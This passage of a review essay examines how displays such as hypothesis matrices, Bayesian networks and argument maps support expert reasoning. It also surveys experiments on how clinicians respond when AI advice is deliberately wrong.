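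Most of the case studies could not test the proposal anyway. Nobody knows how Ludwig died or who committed all the Florence murders, so a hybrid explanation can't be checked against the right answer, and Christie wrote her clues to fit a solution she had already chosen. An experiment would need solved cases with the outcome hidden, and experts who worked on some of them with an interference map and on others with a plain table or no aid. It would also need plenty of cases with a single cause, because a tool that always proposed a hybrid would score well if every true explanation were composite.

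## What makes a display fit expert reasoning, and how matrices and argument maps have performed

Pareschi wants quantum abduction to be cognitively compatible with the experts who use it, but offers no way to measure this. "Cognitively compatible" can mean that a tool's display and steps resemble what experts already do, or that they make it easier to do what the problem requires. The difference matters when experts reason badly. For example, a display that leaves out how common a type of crime is will match the habits of an investigator who never considers it, but won't help the investigator correct the omission.

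### What older theories predict

Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed the theory of cognitive fit in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables kept giving conflicting results. According to the theory, people solve problems faster and more accurately when the format matches the task. Graphs are suited to spotting trends, and tables to looking up exact figures. When the two don't match, the reader has to translate between them, which takes effort and introduces mistakes. If Vessey is right, an investigator will need more than one display during a case. A matrix is suited to judging which hypothesis an injury favors, because it shows the answers side by side. A diagram with arrows is better for working out which other conclusions would fail if a witness were lying.

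The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how experienced people make sense of confusing situations. In their data–frame theory, a frame is a story, map or script that connects a few observations. The frame determines which further facts a person notices, and those facts can change the frame. A person who finds a fact that doesn't fit may extend the frame, explain the fact away or look for a different frame. Experts who reason like this start from a hunch rather than from a complete list of hypotheses. A good display would let them start from a hunch, but would make any fact that doesn't fit conspicuous before they explain it away.

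In 1989, the philosopher Paul Thagard published a theory of explanatory coherence with a program called ECHO, which represents claims as nodes in a network. A hypothesis and an observation that it explains support each other, and contradictory claims compete. ECHO repeatedly adjusts each claim's level of acceptance, depending on its neighbors, until the levels stop changing. Observations receive some support of their own, so the program can't reject them simply because they don't fit an otherwise coherent explanation.

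In ECHO, as in quantum abduction, hypotheses strengthen and weaken one another, but ECHO's links come from a person's judgement about what explains what, not from the similarity of two sentences. ECHO also penalizes complexity by weakening the links when an explanation needs several hypotheses. A hypothesis that explains an observation alone gets a full-strength link, but if three are needed together, each gets a link a third as strong. ECHO would therefore penalize Pareschi's three-part account of Ludwig's death. The theory implies that users of a display need to see the links between hypotheses as well as those between hypotheses and evidence.

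Tim Miller, a computer scientist, drew a more practical conclusion in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he proposed "evaluative AI" that need not recommend an answer. It can help the user filter out unlikely hypotheses or find new ones, and then gives evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user chooses to examine. Kornowicz (2024) explains in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that Miller relied partly on Klein's finding that people first narrow the options intuitively and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain. Miller expects people to repeat fewer of the machine's errors when they rely on evidence instead of a recommendation.

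### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The most thoroughly tested display of rival hypotheses is the matrix used in the analysis of competing hypotheses, which requires no AI. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of the matrix and the evidence down the side, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst then ignores the positive ratings and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest and weakest negative ones. For example, a hypothesis that four reports strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2, so it ranks below a hypothesis that no report supports and one report mildly contradicts, which scores −1.

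The rule echoes Karl Popper's principle that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. That principle suits universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, much better than claims about a single event, where the contradictory report may be wrong. The American and British governments nevertheless recommend the technique to their analysts. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, Congress required structured techniques of this sort in American intelligence work.

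In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported a randomized trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half received training in the technique and had to use it, while the others worked as they liked. All read about a detained person from a region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe and which ones the person had, then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe.

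The technique did not bring the analysts closer to the correct answer, which Bayes' rule gives. Those who used it were slightly less accurate than the others, and their probabilities were less coherent, breaking rules such as the requirement that all four add up to 100%. They also made less use of the tribes' sizes, which Heuer's matrix has no place for. Suppose the person's characteristics were nine times as likely in a member of the smallest tribe as in a member of the largest. Because the largest tribe has nine times as many members, the person would be equally likely to belong to either, but the matrix would show a clear win for the smallest.

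Without any instruction, 80% of the control group rearranged the text into a matrix of their own, while most of the trained analysts disregarded the instruction to count only contradictions. Because most people in both groups had a matrix, the trial provides little evidence about whether having one is better than having none. It tested the official training and procedure, which did not help.

Analysts rarely receive evidence as clean as these percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the technique with reports that varied in source reliability and information credibility. Again, the people who used it gave probabilities that were no more coherent than a control group's.

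The results in legal judgement are similar. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case in which the suspect appeared guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Some had learned the technique and others had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, and their final ratings of the suspect's guilt were similar. Only about a third of the trained students reported using the matrix. In a much smaller experiment, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts.

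The layout of the matrix may matter more than the procedure. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 students and staff at a British university short problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. Some saw Heuer's matrix, some saw a matrix with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, and some read a paragraph about each hypothesis. In one problem, counting only the supporting evidence favoured one hypothesis, while taking account of contradictions favoured the other. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to count only supporting evidence, but Heuer's layout did not have this effect. This is probably because people read along a row more easily than down a column, so they can take in everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next.

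That finding favors the layout of Pareschi's Ludwig table, which also puts hypotheses in rows. But most of the participants were young students, and the researchers had already done the hard part of a real case, filling in the ratings. The researchers also gave such problems to 62 Dutch military analysts, most of whom showed no confirmation bias, so a display designed to correct that bias would have had little to correct.

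An AI system could also apply the technique itself and give the expert only the resulting hypotheses. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 language models on 988 cases from fields such as medical research and accident investigation. They removed the conclusions from each case and asked the models for hypotheses worth investigating. In a second round, the models could use 12 structured techniques, including Heuer's. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the results were used to give each model a chess-style rating. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, while the best and worst models had started about 360 points apart. In some cases the techniques led a model to narrow its list of candidates too far, the fault Pareschi finds in older programs for abduction.

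### Bayesian networks and BARD

A Bayesian network fixes the main defects of Heuer's matrix. It is a diagram in which each node is a claim or an observation and each arrow is an influence. Each node also has a table of probabilities. When the user enters an observation, the software recalculates the other probabilities. The calculation includes prior probabilities, and it gives two reports that depend on the same witness less weight than two independent ones, provided the user has drawn arrows from the witness to both.

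BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) helps groups without mathematical training build such a network. In a Delphi procedure, people work alone, see what the others have produced and then revise their own work. Korb and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams that used BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software. Both groups worked on three reasoning problems with calculable answers over five weeks. The BARD teams did better than the people working alone on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the control group's scores.

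These effects are very large, but they reflect both the network and teamwork, since teams of six to nine people competed against individuals. In an earlier experiment from the same project, people who used the software alone outperformed a group with general training in probability by 0.8 standard deviations, still a large effect. The researchers also wrote the problems to include traps that a Bayesian network avoids. An expert with a real case has to supply the probabilities, and may get them wrong even if the network's arrows are drawn correctly. The trials therefore support BARD only for combining probabilities that are already known.

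### Evidence for every hypothesis and a recommendation for none

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI around a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction compares the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true with its probability if one of the rival hypotheses is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of 0 means the observation has no bearing on it.

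Suppose that Gudden's injuries have a probability of 0.6 if Ludwig was murdered and 0.2 if he was not. Dividing the first by the second gives 3, and the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, is the weight of the injuries. If Ludwig's fatalistic letters have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, their weight is about −1.39. The weights add up to −0.29, which multiplies the odds of murder by 0.75. If the probability of murder was 0.5 before, it would now be 0.43. A historian could see from the separate weights that the letters slightly outweigh the injuries, and could dispute either weight. Adding the weights is valid only if the observations are independent given the hypothesis, which the program assumed. Le and colleagues also suggest letting experts reduce the weight of evidence they consider unimportant, such as dense hair in a photograph of a patient's skin.

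They tested the design on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices, and the researchers scored their answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

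| Display | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence for it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence for every price did best and took no longer than the others. Le and colleagues call the last two columns over-reliance and under-reliance, but those columns measure only agreement, because nobody recorded a judgement before seeing the evidence.

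Whether this display is the better choice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is wrong about 10 houses in 100 and the percentages in the table stay the same. People who see the prediction would agree with it about 7 times when it was wrong and reject it about 16 times when it was right, making 23 mistakes in total. People who see the evidence for every price would make about 5 and 22 of these mistakes, or 27 in total. The two displays would lead to the same number of mistakes if the AI were wrong about 24 times in 100. The case for withholding recommendations therefore weakens as the AI becomes more accurate.

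Evidence can mislead people as badly as a recommendation. Le and colleagues gave the same houses to another 95 people and asked them to explain their choices. Those who saw the evidence for every price often noticed when two prices had similar support, which a single prediction does not show. But for one house whose correct price was high, everyone chose medium because all the evidence favored a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one.

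Kornowicz tested evaluative AI on a different task and found no benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. One group worked without AI help, a comparison that Le and colleagues did not make, and had an average Brier score of 0.200 (lower is better). People who saw only the AI's estimate scored 0.173, and people who were automatically shown the evidence for and against scored 0.185. Those who had to click to see the evidence, as Miller's idea of user control suggests, scored 0.230, not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The differences were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that evaluative AI did harm.

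Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click opened the evidence for all four individuals. When asked how they had decided, 55% of this group mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 92% of those without AI. The evidence seems to have partly replaced people's own examination of the case.

The results may conflict because the number of hypotheses differed. Kornowicz's question had two possible answers, so any fact in favor of a high income counted equally against a low one, and listing the evidence for each added little to an ordinary explanation. With three prices, or five accounts of a king's death, the same layout can show that a second hypothesis has nearly as much support as the first. Neither experiment involved experts, although Miller intended the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) comes closer to such decisions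 with a program that displays the evidence for and against several skin-cancer diagnoses, but when Kornowicz reviewed the field later that year, nobody had tested it on users.

### GroundWork

An argument map can show why a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis, which a matrix leaves out. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who reason from collections of documents. The system combines a matrix with a map based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The doubtful Y-chromosome evidence in the Bossetti case illustrates the model's six components.

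| Component | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion in dispute | Someone other than Bossetti left the DNA |
| Grounds | The evidence for the claim | The Y chromosome in the sample differs from that of his known male relatives |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence relevant | Men in the same paternal line share a Y chromosome |
| Backing | The support for that rule | Research on inheritance |
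| Qualifier | A limit on the claim | Probably |
| Rebuttal | A condition under which the claim may fail | The man who raised him was not his biological father |

An interference map draws this argument as a single red arrow, which leaves nowhere to record the rebuttal. In Toulmin's form, a geneticist can accept the grounds and the warrant and still reject the claim because of the rebuttal.

A language model first breaks the documents into these components and links each one to its source passage. This record stays fixed, and the user builds an argument in a separate workspace from these components or new ones they write. The AI can suggest evidence, missing warrants or rebuttals, but these enter the argument only if the user accepts them. If the user later changes the argument, the system marks the AI's earlier summaries as out of date.

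To compare two or more claims, the user opens a matrix with the claims in columns and the evidence in rows. The AI marks each item as supporting or attacking each claim, and the items that best distinguish the claims appear at the top. Vink and colleagues demonstrate this by using five public reports to examine whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence, such as the country's dependence on China, described conditions that both sides accept. The matrix was useful because it showed that the reports could not settle the question. Counting the evidence for one side would have concealed this.

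Although a person must accept each of the AI's suggestions, some of its other contributions take effect without approval. Its marks in the matrix count immediately and stay until the user overrides them. The AI also selects what to extract from the documents, and the matrix omits items that the AI rates as neutral. A user who accepts only sound suggestions can therefore still commit an omission error by missing a document that the AI passed over.

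A medical demonstration shows the advantage of making warrants visible. A researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 items of evidence in favor and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from experiments on mice. In the trial with patients, tumors responded in 27.7% of those who received the drug and in 36.0% of those who received only the existing treatment. The claim that the drug helps patients depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the sources states. The system displays this assumption as an inferred warrant, so the researcher can question it and restrict the claim to mice.

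The map can also show how much depends on one source. In a demonstration based on the lawsuit over the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a lawyer sets aside one investigation report, and half of the evidence for the families' claim against the Air Force disappears. These demonstrations show what the system can display, but their users are fictional, so they aren't evidence of what a busy lawyer would notice.

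Vink and colleagues also showed GroundWork to four real experts, a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist, in guided sessions of about an hour each. The experts recognized the components from their own work but assembled them in different orders. The attorney usually starts with a claim and looks for material to support it, while the data analyst collects material until a conclusion emerges. They also wanted to know how much weight each item should get. The attorney gives a supreme court more weight than a lower court, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not passed peer review, but a link marked "supports" doesn't show either judgement.

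The data analyst had a more basic reservation, that a system that sorts documents might save time but take away the understanding this analyst gains by sorting them by hand. The sessions show how four people would fit GroundWork into their work, but not whether it improves judgements, because nobody solved one case with it and a comparable case without it.

### Whether a familiar display preserves errors

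The trial with British analysts suggests that a familiar display does little to correct errors. Most of the control group made a matrix without being asked, so the format evidently suits how analysts work, but a matrix doesn't prompt them to consider how common each hypothesis was to begin with. The attorney's habit of starting from a claim raises a similar concern. It suits a lawyer representing a client, but a detective who starts with a suspect and looks for support may overlook everyone else. GroundWork accommodates both ways of working, so it is easy to adopt but does not change the detective's habit.

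Imitating human reasoning more closely could make matters worse. Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked people to rate the individual arguments in a legal dispute before and after deciding it. As people moved towards a verdict, their ratings shifted to agree with it. ECHO can reproduce this pattern because its links work in both directions, so a successful hypothesis makes the evidence for it more acceptable. A forensic tool should not copy this pattern, because the quality of a DNA sample does not depend on how guilty the suspect looks.

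Of these tools, BARD least resembles ordinary reasoning, since few people think in tables of conditional probabilities, yet it has the best results for accuracy. It succeeded on problems that suited it, but those results still show that a tool can help people without imitating how they reason. It is therefore more useful for a display to match an expert's vocabulary and order of work than their way of reasoning. An immunologist should be able to enter a finding in immunological terms at any point in the analysis. The display should then prompt for what experts tend to leave out, such as prior probabilities and whether two reports share a source.

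An expert may find those questions annoying, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a display works. A better test would use solved cases in which the experts' usual method gives the wrong answer, and count how many experts reach the right answer with each display. Researchers would first have to find out which errors the experts make, since the Dutch analysts mostly lacked the bias that Heuer's technique is meant to correct.

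### Showing a hybrid beside its parts

None of these trials included a hybrid hypothesis, but they offer some guidance on how to display one. The hybrid should have its own row beneath the simpler hypotheses, so that readers can compare it with each of them, and the rows should not have totals. In the Ludwig table, Heuer's rule of counting contradictions would misleadingly favour the hybrid. Suicide and medical accident have five crosses each, struggle has three and murder has two, while the hybrid has only the half-cross under drowning, because it gets a tick wherever any of its parts has one. Almost any hybrid would win under this rule, however improbable the combination. The simpler rows also need labels such as "suicide alone", because the weight of evidence compares hypotheses that exclude one another.

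Miller suggests presenting contrastive evidence, which supports one hypothesis rather than another. This is particularly useful in the Ludwig table, where the hybrid and murder hypotheses differ only on drowning and the seizure. A display that put those two columns first, as GroundWork does with its most informative rows, would show a historian at a glance how little evidence supports the hybrid's lead.

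A hybrid also needs evidence for how its parts fit together. One possible hybrid is that Ludwig attacked Gudden because the doctor tried to stop him from drowning himself. The letters are evidence of Ludwig's despair and the injuries are evidence of a struggle, but neither is evidence that he attacked Gudden for trying to stop him. An argument map could make that link a separate claim with its own grounds and rebuttals. However, GroundWork has only limited support for conditional claims, and in this hybrid the attack happens only if Ludwig was already trying to kill himself.

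## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To test whether clinicians notice a tool's mistakes, researchers typically have them judge a series of cases with advice that is right for some and wrong for others, then compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. Some teams write the wrong advice themselves so they can control how many errors there are and how serious they are. Others use a working program and count the errors it makes. Those errors are realistic, but the researchers can't control how many there are or which cases they affect.

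The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but a researcher who compares only the two kinds of advice will report a gap of 25, which includes the 15 points that correct advice adds. Several of the best-known results are gaps of this kind.

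### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues published the most widely cited experiment in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to make the product seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

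| Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so experience made a difference mainly when the advice was wrong. Even then, it only partly protected the radiologists from error. Someone who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have been right about 28 of them, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would have scored about 71% and the inexperienced ones about 62%.

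These figures are a poor guide to routine screening, where advice is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. If it were wrong once in 40 cases, and the accuracy rates with right and wrong advice stayed the same, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 78% of the time. Those rates might change, since people may check less carefully when errors are rare. The figures also compare wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading.

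A smaller experiment in the same review did include unaided reading, and tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the result is again evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how often it occurs.

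The review describes another experiment that casts doubt on the name "automation bias". Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. If that result holds generally, part of the problem is how doctors take advice from any source. Warnings about the tool may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

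### Physicians with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

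Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with some wrong advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so these averages include people who never saw the advice.

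The gap was probably much larger in the three cases that contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole difference came from the cases with errors and was about 28 points there. The physicians would then have scored roughly 85% on those cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so its results can't show how much of this loss the wrong advice caused. It caused all of the loss if the physicians would have scored 85% on those three cases unaided, and none if they would have scored 57%. In the second case, they only missed the help that the other group received.

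*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing comparison, although with different doctors and cases. Fifty physicians used either conventional resources alone or the same resources plus GPT-4. Their median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. If correct advice helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, most of their 14-point gap was harm from the wrong advice. But Goh's physicians had to prompt the model themselves, while Qazi's received a finished recommendation for each case, which may be easier to use.

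Wrong advice still influenced the doctors in this trial after they had taken 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had taken it.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated these case ratings from the ratings of three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this display scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The researchers call it a behavioural nudge, but it also gave the physicians new information about which recommendations to doubt, so some of the gain may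 have come from the extra opinions rather than greater vigilance. The lights would be least useful where all three models shared the same misconception.

### Time pressure and a program's own errors

Rosbach and colleagues recorded unaided judgements and used a real program. They had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and then ran it on images from three collections. It counted cells very accurately in about half of the study images and made substantial errors in the rest. Such software often performs this unevenly when a laboratory's slides differ from those used to develop it.

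The experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, and 38 of those switches were mistakes. So the low automation bias rate of 7% reflects the experts' reluctance to change their judgements more than their skill in telling good advice from bad.

To test time pressure, the researchers gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgements out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. This is weak evidence, because the difference of 8.4 points is based on only 19 judgements in each condition, has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

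There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means adopting the AI's figure completely, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. This may have been sensible, because the AI reduced their average error by about 3 points with the countdown (from 15.3 to 12.2) and by about 2 points without it (from 13.6 to 11.7), though the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

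In other experiments, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens still waiting. A pathologist there can spend an extra minute on a puzzling slide and make it up on an easy one.

The experts felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and relied on it more when they felt sure. Agreeing with the AI may have created some of that confidence, so the result doesn't show that confident people are more gullible. But a hospital could not catch these errors by asking doctors to double-check only the answers they feel unsure about.

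### Experience and the task at hand

Among these 28 pathology experts, the reliance score was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, or about 0.18 lower for those with over 15 years than for those with under five. Only two of the experts had under five years, and highly experienced experts may have scored low partly because they ignored useful help.

An experiment with trainees found a much larger difference. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Each report had one version with a suitable AI estimate of the cancer risk and another with an estimate wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents in Ankara each saw one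 version of every case and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later.

| Residents | Right recommendation with right estimate | Right recommendation with wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First to third year | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth year | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the malignant cases, the junior residents made the right recommendation in 23 of 25 judgements when the estimate was right, but in only 12 of 25 when it falsely suggested a low risk. Such a mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis. The false estimates did not affect the senior residents, but in Dratsch's study the accuracy of some radiologists with far more experience still fell by 37 percentage points.

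The design probably explains much of this contrast. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret images, while the residents read reports that already put the findings into words. Someone who knew what those words implied could see that the AI's number didn't fit. On a five-point scale, the senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, and the junior residents' was 3. All of the senior residents had also completed a breast-imaging rotation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of specific training from the effect of extra years in radiology. It also lacked a comparison in which residents judged the cases without AI.

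Research on wounds suggests that specific knowledge matters. Kücking (2024) found that non-specialists had the most to gain from an AI that assessed wounds for maceration, skin damage from prolonged moisture, but were also the most likely to accept its errors. A later study, Kücking, Busch and colleagues' *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026), included a baseline. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that wrong advice in this study of 223 health professionals pushed accuracy below that baseline, which is direct evidence of harm, and that right advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. They probably mean ten times the odds, because no probability above 10% can rise tenfold. For someone who is right half of the time, ten times the odds would mean being right 91%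 of the time.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured how accurately people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6. At those rates, the AI would raise students' average accuracy unless it was wrong in more than about 58% of cases. Few hospitals would buy a program with an error rate close to that, but even with a better one, some patients would lose a correct diagnosis because of the AI's wrong advice.

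Senior doctors can gain a lot too. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), AI raised emergency medicine specialists' performance by 42.6 points on subtle cases of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. These specialists were experienced in emergency care but weren't radiologists, which may be why reviews that treat experience as a single quantity get mixed results. For example, Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians tended to gain less from AI, but not consistently.

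### Pooled results

According to Ethical Psychology (2026), a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard and colleagues covered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields, and found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit the same figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, so it should not be counted as two independent findings. The increase is relative, so doctors who would otherwise get 20% of cases wrong would get about 25% wrong with bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues also cite Goddard's review for the rate at which clinicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which ranged from 6% to 11%. Their own rate of 7% falls within that range, but most of the earlier studies concerned yes-or-no decisions and none concerned pathology.

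More recent pooled data suggest that doctors ignore good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which over 300 medical professionals examined knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. They made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's opinion. In most of the studies, the researchers had set the AI to be right about 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The pooled odds ratios imply that wrong advice overturned roughly one in six of the correct judgements it contradicted, while right advice corrected only a little over a third of the wrong ones.

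Accuracy still rose, by 3.5 points in the pooled analysis, although the abstract reports 2. It even rose in two studies where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. This is possible because an AI that is less accurate overall can still be right about cases that the doctor gets wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases, but this figure depends on an unusual definition of appropriate reliance. When a doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted as appropriate only if the doctor became more confident after seeing the advice, so a radiologist who was already certain and kept the correct diagnosis lowered the score.

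There is too little evidence on language models for a reliable pooled estimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies, but could combine only two for diagnostic accuracy. The combined result was compatible with the models making doctors much less or much more accurate. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed an average improvement of 4.9 points, but a new study's result could be expected to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. As in Goh's trial, doctors with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

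### Why the rates differ so much

Published figures for over-reliance run from 6% to about 80%, partly because researchers use different denominators. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases and is right about 80 of them unaided. The AI is wrong about 20 cases, and the doctor's first answer is right in 16 of these. The doctor abandons four of those 16 right answers because of the AI's wrong advice. In the other 80 cases, the doctor starts with 64 right answers and corrects eight of the 16 wrong ones because of the AI's advice. The results below all describe this doctor.

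| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned, as a share of all assisted judgements | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Correct answers overturned, as a share of those that wrong advice contradicted | 4 / 16 | 25% |
| Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 72/80 − 12/20 | 30 points |
| Increase in the risk of an error when the advice is wrong | from 4/20 to 8/20 | 100% |
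| Change in overall accuracy | from 80/100 to 84/100 | +4 points |

Rosbach's 7% is a figure of the first kind, and Dratsch's 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is of the third. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), which also compares right with wrong advice, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly with right advice and 40.0% with wrong advice. Much of the difference between the three studies' results comes from how they were calculated, so comparing them directly could make mammography seem an especially dangerous place to use AI.

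Some of these results depend directly on how often the advice is wrong. If the doctor in the example received wrong advice in only five of every 100 cases and behaved the same way, the first figure would fall from 4% to 1%, while the second would stay at 25%. How often the advice is wrong may also change behaviour. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the next ones. The Ankara residents had no such introduction, and about half of the estimates they saw were far from the truth. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. An experiment full of obvious errors may therefore make participants more careful than they would be at work.

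Errors also differ in how easy they are to spot. A cancer risk that is wrong by 40 points contradicts the rest of the report. In Rosbach's study, an AI estimate of 27% tumour cells counted as wrong if the true figure was 23%, because the threshold lies between them. Few experts could see such a difference, so accepting the higher figure is weak evidence of inattention.

### What written cases leave out

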